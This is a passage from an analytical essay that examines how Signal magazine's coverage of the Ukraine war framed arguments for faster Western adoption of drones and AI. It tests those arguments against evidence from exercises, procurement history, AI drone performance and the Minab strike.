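Several of Signal's reports are more cautious about AI than the general demand for speed would suggest. AFCEA's *TechNet International 2025 Coverage* (2025) includes an article from Brussels headlined "Lesson From Ukraine: Algorithms Cannot Replace Mission-Driven Humans". According to its summary, NATO leaders urged members to embrace innovation while empowering their soldiers. In Frankfurt that December, Bill Edwards, a retired colonel who works on counter-drone operations for the contractor ENSCO, said he had not seen a drone swarm in Ukraine, where many drones may be in the air at once but no central system commands them. Outside research, including RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, also describes a smaller role for AI than the headlines suggest. The RUSI paper puts more weight on connecting systems and data.

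NATO officials speaking in Brussels in June 2026 were more impatient. Capt. Raffaele Rotella of NATO's communications and information agency said the alliance was adopting AI faster than many people assume, "but not yet fast enough". He praised the exceptional speed with which NATO bought its own version of Maven. Claudio Palestini, who heads technology adoption at NATO headquarters, said requirements are sometimes obsolete by the time the alliance awards a contract (AFCEA, *NATO Prioritizes Rapid Procurement, Industry Collaboration*, 2026). He described one alternative, leasing equipment or paying for a service so that the supplier has to keep it current.

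A 2025 NATO plan allows up to 24 months to bring a new technology into use. That is slow for small drones, where speakers at Frankfurt said new technology arrives within weeks or months, though it may be fast for an alliance. A two-year purchase can still work if the equipment is easy to change later. DIANA, NATO's program for startups, announced six challenges for 2027, fewer than it had once planned, and included autonomy for uncrewed systems among them.

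### TechNet Augusta 2026

Signal's coverage shifted from jamming to command networks at the August 2026 conference in Augusta. Of the six headlines on the magazine's conference page, two concern Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new system for sharing data and directing forces, and one of those quotes a leader who calls the system "ready". None of the six mentions Ukraine, drones or electronic warfare.

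On August 20, the last day of the conference, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a less confident assessment. *Army Modernization* (2026) says the Army needs better schedule and cost information to support expanding the network. DefenseScoop reported that the auditors think the gaps in this information make it uncertain whether the Army can extend the system across the force, and could leave soldiers without reliable communications. Both assessments can be right, because the system may work well for the units that have it while the Army does not know when it can equip the rest or what that would cost.

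In AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026), Paul Reese of the Army's Combined Arms Center described VICTOR, an AI system that will draw on more than 1,600 databases of doctrine, course material and reports from exercises and operations. The Army planned to begin releasing it in October 2026. VICTOR is meant to help officials decide what the Army should change, and how fast, in light of conflicts including those in Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon. People will make the final decisions. The system should also be able to show when a large part of the force is ignoring official doctrine, which may mean that the doctrine is wrong.

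The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* explains that VICTOR gives soldiers a single combined answer, which could spare them a lot of searching. But such an answer may hide how weak the original evidence was, as happened when writers repeated the forecast hit rate for AI-guided drones as fact. A system that finds the same figure in a dozen documents could easily treat it as well supported unless it traces each copy to its source.

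The conference's most concrete account of the war came from two junior officers who had recently advised the US-led mission supporting Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission, Army signal officers say service still needs* (2026) reports that one of them, 1st Lt. R. Forrest Ansell Jr., said Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day and need AI because human analysts cannot get through it quickly enough.

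The other officer, Capt. Josiah Turner, had published a paper on the subject a few weeks earlier, *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace* (Turner, 2026). He writes that Russian forces can attack a target as little as three minutes after detecting it. In a recent test of the Army's new command system, soldiers could need 30 minutes to take down a command post. Turner also reports that Ukraine loses more than 3,000 handheld radios and 300 Starlink satellite terminals a month. At that rate, an army needs radios it can afford to lose and a way to repair damaged ones close to the front.

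Turner told the conference that American soldiers often cannot make such repairs because they rely on company technicians or depots. Even a soldier who can fix a radio may be unable to configure it if the manufacturer holds the software key. At the summit near Washington the same month, Scott Menoher of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force argued that companies should stay involved after they deliver a system so they can keep improving it. That would help with updates but could deepen the dependence Turner wants to end. The Army has begun to test how well its units manage alone. During the latest trial of the new command system at Fort Irwin, it barred suppliers' staff from the training area.

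## Does the war support the case for faster adoption?

The people Signal quotes rarely explain in full why the war in Ukraine should make Western forces adopt drones and AI faster. Written out, their "urgency argument" has four premises:

1. Ukraine adapts its weapons and software in days or weeks.
2. Western governments take years to buy theirs.
3. Future wars will resemble this one.
4. AI and autonomy supply much of Ukraine's speed.

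The conclusion is that Western forces should adopt such technology much faster and accept more risk in doing so.

Signal's speakers stated the two premises about pace openly. Enrique Oti described soldiers writing code at the front, and Claudio Palestini complained that NATO's requirements can be obsolete by the time it awards a contract. Maj. Nelson Godbolt came close to stating the premise about future wars. AFCEA reported him saying that the US Army is investing more in command and control, the systems it uses to direct its forces, because it understands that what Russia and Ukraine are doing to each other "could be done to us". The speakers mostly assumed the premise about AI. SIGNAL Magazine reported that Vice Adm. Thomas Daum predicted in Frankfurt that software would become a decisive feature of military power, but he was talking about digitizing forces in general. Bill Edwards, who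 had seen no drone swarms in Ukraine, was skeptical.

### Days in Ukraine, years in the West

At a symposium in Wiesbaden, Germany, in July 2025, Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said that a Ukrainian brigade can work directly with a manufacturer and get innovations in days instead of years (Lopez, 2025, *Supreme Allied Commander Europe Says NATO Looking to Innovate Like Ukrainians*). He wanted every NATO military to find a way to match that pace. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's own news service, reported only this speech, and Grynkewich gave no example of a product or how long it took. He also told defense companies in the audience that NATO had "a shopping list".

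His account is believable for small changes. If a brigade's drones stop working on one frequency, the brigade can ask the workshop for a different radio in the next batch. This works only if the manufacturer listens. A Ukrainian regimental commander quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Ukraine is a Crucible of Innovation, Not a Perfect Blueprint* complained that Western drones fail as soon as they encounter Russian jamming, and that most of the manufacturers ignore reports of flaws.

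More difficult technology has taken far longer, even in Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides have worked on machine vision, the basis of last-stage guidance, since at least mid-2023. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with this technology for almost two years still called it "raw". Both armies had meanwhile turned to fiber-optic drones, a simple update of wire-guided weapons used for decades. Russia moved first, and by June 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production. So Ukraine can adapt in days, but mainly when the change is small and soldiers can quickly see whether it works.

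There is good evidence that Western purchasing is slow. Kathleen Hicks, US deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) that the Pentagon normally needs two years to plan, budget and obtain money for something new. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, a stopgap law largely freezes spending at its previous level. The Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under such laws since 2011. Hicks and Sherman have an interest in showing how hard reform was, but the late budgets are on the public record.

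The Pentagon has sometimes bought equipment quickly. As defense secretary, Robert Gates pushed through the purchase of tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs, for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Congress's auditors concluded that the program succeeded because it relied on proven technology, set minimal requirements and tested vehicles while factories were building them. It also had steady support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget, which is why a former program manager doubted that most other programs could copy it.

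These examples weaken the argument that slow purchasing is a reason to accept more risk. A commander who accepts more risk can shorten the delay that comes from testing, but not the delay that comes from waiting for Congress to pass a budget. Grynkewich also contrasts the days needed to change a product with the years needed to buy one, which are different tasks. The US equivalent of a Ukrainian brigade's new radio is a software update to equipment the Army already owns, where the gap is probably much smaller.

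### Will the next war look like this one?

James Andreasen, who was the main contact in Kyiv for the US-led mission supporting Ukraine, often heard senior American leaders say that their forces would "fight differently". Andreasen (2026) answers them in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan* with the results of Combined Resolve, an exercise in Bavaria in April and May 2026. About 3,500 Americans took part, most of them from an armored brigade, and Ukrainian drone teams joined the force playing the enemy. The brigade had the Army's standard electronic warfare and counter-drone equipment, but Ukrainian drones still found its moving vehicles within minutes, partly because of the dust the vehicles raised. Simulated strikes then eliminated the brigade, and the exercise's controllers had to put vehicles back into play so that training could continue.

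Andreasen helped arrange the Ukrainians' participation. He expected the Americans to lose and hoped that a heavy defeat would push Army leaders to issue drones faster. His interpretation therefore calls for some caution, although the Ukrainians won despite restrictions on what they could do.

The article he disputes attributes the prominence of drones in Ukraine largely to poor maneuver and weak airpower, especially Russia's. It predicts that drones would be "dangerous but limited" against an army that combines tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft well. Combined Resolve is evidence against that prediction, because an American armored brigade is supposed to be good at combining forces this way. But one exercise cannot show how a whole campaign would go. The Cipher Brief's contributor, who served with a special operations task force against the Islamic State, points out that the United States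 has kept its most formidable forces out of the war, including its newest fighter aircraft. If those aircraft could destroy drone crews and their communications before an attack, the brigade might do much better, though a strong enemy would have modern aircraft too.

American planners worry most about China, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. Most FPV drones can fly only a fraction of that distance, so they could help defend a beach but not cross the strait.

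Some lessons from Ukraine depend much less than others on the next war being similar. Godbolt's main point, that armies must train to fight without a clear radio spectrum, would hold in almost any war against a capable enemy, because any such enemy can jam radios. Spending heavily on one kind of short-range attack drone is riskier, because the drones are worth buying only if the next war also involves ground forces fighting at close range. Godbolt also warned that the satellite links that helped Ukraine may not work as well next time.

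### What AI contributes

The evidence on AI has changed a good deal since the Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. The institute worked from public sources, including statements by drone makers and officials, who usually have reasons to exaggerate. This makes its modest finding more credible. It cited footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognize a target 500 meters away, and that drones with machine vision had trouble following moving targets.

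The institute also described Russian trials of an early drone swarm. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that could choose and strike a target without an operator's approval. If the report is accurate, these drones were much closer to fully autonomous weapons than drones with last-stage guidance are.

Danylo Tsvok took charge of the Ukrainian defense ministry's new AI center in 2026. He told the Associated Press (2026) in April that AI was already helping Ukraine to hold territory and that using it was "about our survival". He expected closely connected weapons and software to secure the front line in three to five years, and said the aim was not complete autonomy. His view carries weight because he can see programs that outsiders can't, but he also runs a center that needs money, some of which comes from Britain's defense ministry. President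 Volodymyr Zelenskyy had recently said that ground robots supported more than 20,000 missions in three months. The total does not separate robots that steer themselves from those that soldiers steer by remote control.

AI-guided attack drones seem to have spread quickly that year. In July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous drones battering Russian supply lines. The newsletter illustrated the article with a social media picture of a drone about to hit a van. Such images show that the drones exist and sometimes work, but they are poor evidence of how often they work, since soldiers have little reason to post their misses.

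The reporter Joanna Kakissis watched a test of one of these drones for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026). A company called The Fourth Law makes the drone, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it. A pilot flew it toward an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car and let go of the controls. The drone flew itself the rest of the way. Its onboard computer runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage and takes over for the last 500 meters, or 18 seconds at 100 kilometers per hour.

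The test suggests progress since 2025, because the drone followed a moving vehicle and its software takes over at the distance at which earlier cameras had failed. But the test was easy, with one car in a field the company had chosen. The number of units using the drone does not show how many drones they fly or how often they hit their targets. There is still no published measurement from across the front to test the 2024 forecast of an 80% hit rate.

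Noah Sylvia of RUSI gave a broader assessment on November 26, 2026, based on observations and conversations in Ukraine. He found that Ukrainian systems frequently use AI for narrow jobs, such as tracking objects in video or navigating without satellites, but rarely for more. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets, for example, can in theory shoot down drones by themselves, but users and technicians told him that this function was immature and largely ineffective because the developers lacked good training data, so operators normally fire the turrets by remote control. Sylvia did not count systems or compare units with and without AI, so he cannot say how much AI adds. But his sources use the equipment and had little reason to understate its performance.

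Sylvia argues that connecting systems and data has contributed more to success than AI has. DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, lets soldiers see reports from many units and sensors in one place. Andreasen likewise credits the Ukrainian victory in Bavaria mainly to how drone crews shared information through DELTA. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a podcast guest attributes Ukraine's recent battlefield improvement partly to better use of drones, but much more to coordinating them with infantry and artillery.

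The premise about AI therefore looks weak. Last-stage guidance is valuable against jamming, but it does not make an army adapt faster. AI also saves labor. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that it is building drones and ground robots that let one operator run several at once. Armies with enough pilots have less to gain from this.

The premises about Ukraine's pace and about AI also conflict. Ukraine adapts quickly partly because brigades and small companies can act without waiting for permission. Sylvia found that the same decentralization makes it hard to collect the consistent data that advanced AI needs. A country that copied this independence might find AI harder to adopt, and imposing common data standards to solve that problem might slow its adaptation.

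### How much risk is worth taking

Even if every premise were true, it would not follow that Western forces should take the same risks as Ukraine, which, as Maj. Gen. Keith Phillips observed, has little choice. For a country at peace, the harm from waiting depends on whether a war starts before the better equipment arrives. Buying early is also risky, because enemies may have learned to jam a drone's radio by the time it has spent two years in a warehouse.

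Supporters of faster adoption can reply that waiting also kills people, and the MRAP is a strong example. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among American troops riding in MRAPs were about 75% lower than in Humvees. If the vehicle explains the whole difference, about three in four of the casualties in Humvees were avoidable, and more troops died with every month of delay. An army also cannot wait until a war begins to teach its soldiers to use drones. But the MRAP used proven technology, so the Pentagon could move fast by cutting requirements and delays, without relying on an invention that might fail.

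The case for faster adoption also depends on the kind of risk involved. Soldiers can learn from a training drone crash that wastes some money, but a mistake in choosing targets can kill civilians, and no later software update can undo those deaths. This is why a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab has become part of the debate about speed.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The Pentagon had not released its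 findings by late November.

Many people can check targets at once, so the 86-second average does not measure how long anyone spent checking the school. Outdated intelligence can cause a wrongful strike in a slow campaign too. But a faster campaign needs more checkers or quicker checks to catch the same number of errors. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the deaths in Minab are a reason to ask whether checking kept up with the strikes, but they do not prove that AI was the cause.

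### Replicator and the drone memorandum

The US government had already accepted much of the argument for urgency. On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The first round would cost about $1 billion over two years.

Replicator's results are hard to judge because the Pentagon kept many details secret. Hicks and Sherman cite a former military official who said that by June 2025, two months before the deadline, "hundreds" of systems had reached troops and thousands more were under contract. They say they do not know whether Replicator met its goal on time. The Pentagon later moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays, according to the Wall Street Journal. In December 2025 the US commander in the Indo-Pacific said the effort was "very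 much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

Sixteen months after Replicator's launch, many officials working on it from outside the Pentagon thought its biggest problem was that it was too small, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Chris Brose, an executive at Anduril, also wanted a much larger program. He may well be right, but Anduril makes drones and could benefit from the expansion.

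The next administration set a more ambitious target. In a memorandum of July 10, 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that US units lacked the small, lethal drones that modern war requires. He blamed the previous administration, which had launched Replicator, for red tape. According to DefenseScoop, he wanted the United States to dominate in small drones by the end of 2027 and listed risk-taking among the national qualities that would make this possible.

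Hegseth later announced a billion-dollar program to buy more than 300,000 drones, starting with small attack drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That allows at most about $3,300 per drone, several times what many FPV drones cost in Ukraine, though the program also aims to lower prices. The Pentagon was still changing who runs the effort a year after the memorandum. On June 29, 2026, it created a manager for uncrewed systems through *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026).

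It is too early to say whether the United States will meet the 2027 target. The American brigade's defeat in Bavaria, about ten months after the memorandum, is a sign that at least one important formation was not ready. Andreasen's explanation suggests that more drones alone would not have prevented the defeat, because the Ukrainians won mainly by how they worked together.

### Did Signal influence policy?

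The war influenced American policy. Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that drones accounted for most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. When Hicks described Replicator, she spoke of "building on what we've seen in Ukraine", quoted in The Cipher Brief's *DoD's Replicator Drone Concept Builds on Lessons Learned in Ukraine*. But Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator's main purpose was to deter China. In a London speech, Hicks also cautioned that the war had shown technology alone would not decide future conflicts, according to Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*.

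Signal also clearly carried the urgency argument to its readers, since it repeatedly reported calls from officials and suppliers for faster adoption. This does not show that the magazine caused any policy. The closest thing to a claim of influence appears in AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery*, about a 2024 Army directive that overhauled how the service develops and buys software. The article says that people had discussed the need for such reforms at many AFCEA conferences and that the reforms were now "becoming reality".

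That shows only that the discussion came before the directive. Officials who speak at AFCEA's conferences often work for the institutions that write the policies, so a speech and a later directive may both come from a decision the Army was already making. Officials can also use a conference to win support for a plan they already have.

Hicks and Sherman trace the idea for Replicator to a different source, a recommendation that Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, made in June 2023. Hicks and Shanaberger worked on it largely alone for a few weeks before consulting the military services. Indo-Pacific Command had also recently told Pentagon leaders how such drones could help it. Hicks and her colleagues may have read Signal, but showing that the magazine changed their minds would require more evidence, such as an internal memo citing an article or an official's account of being persuaded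 by one.
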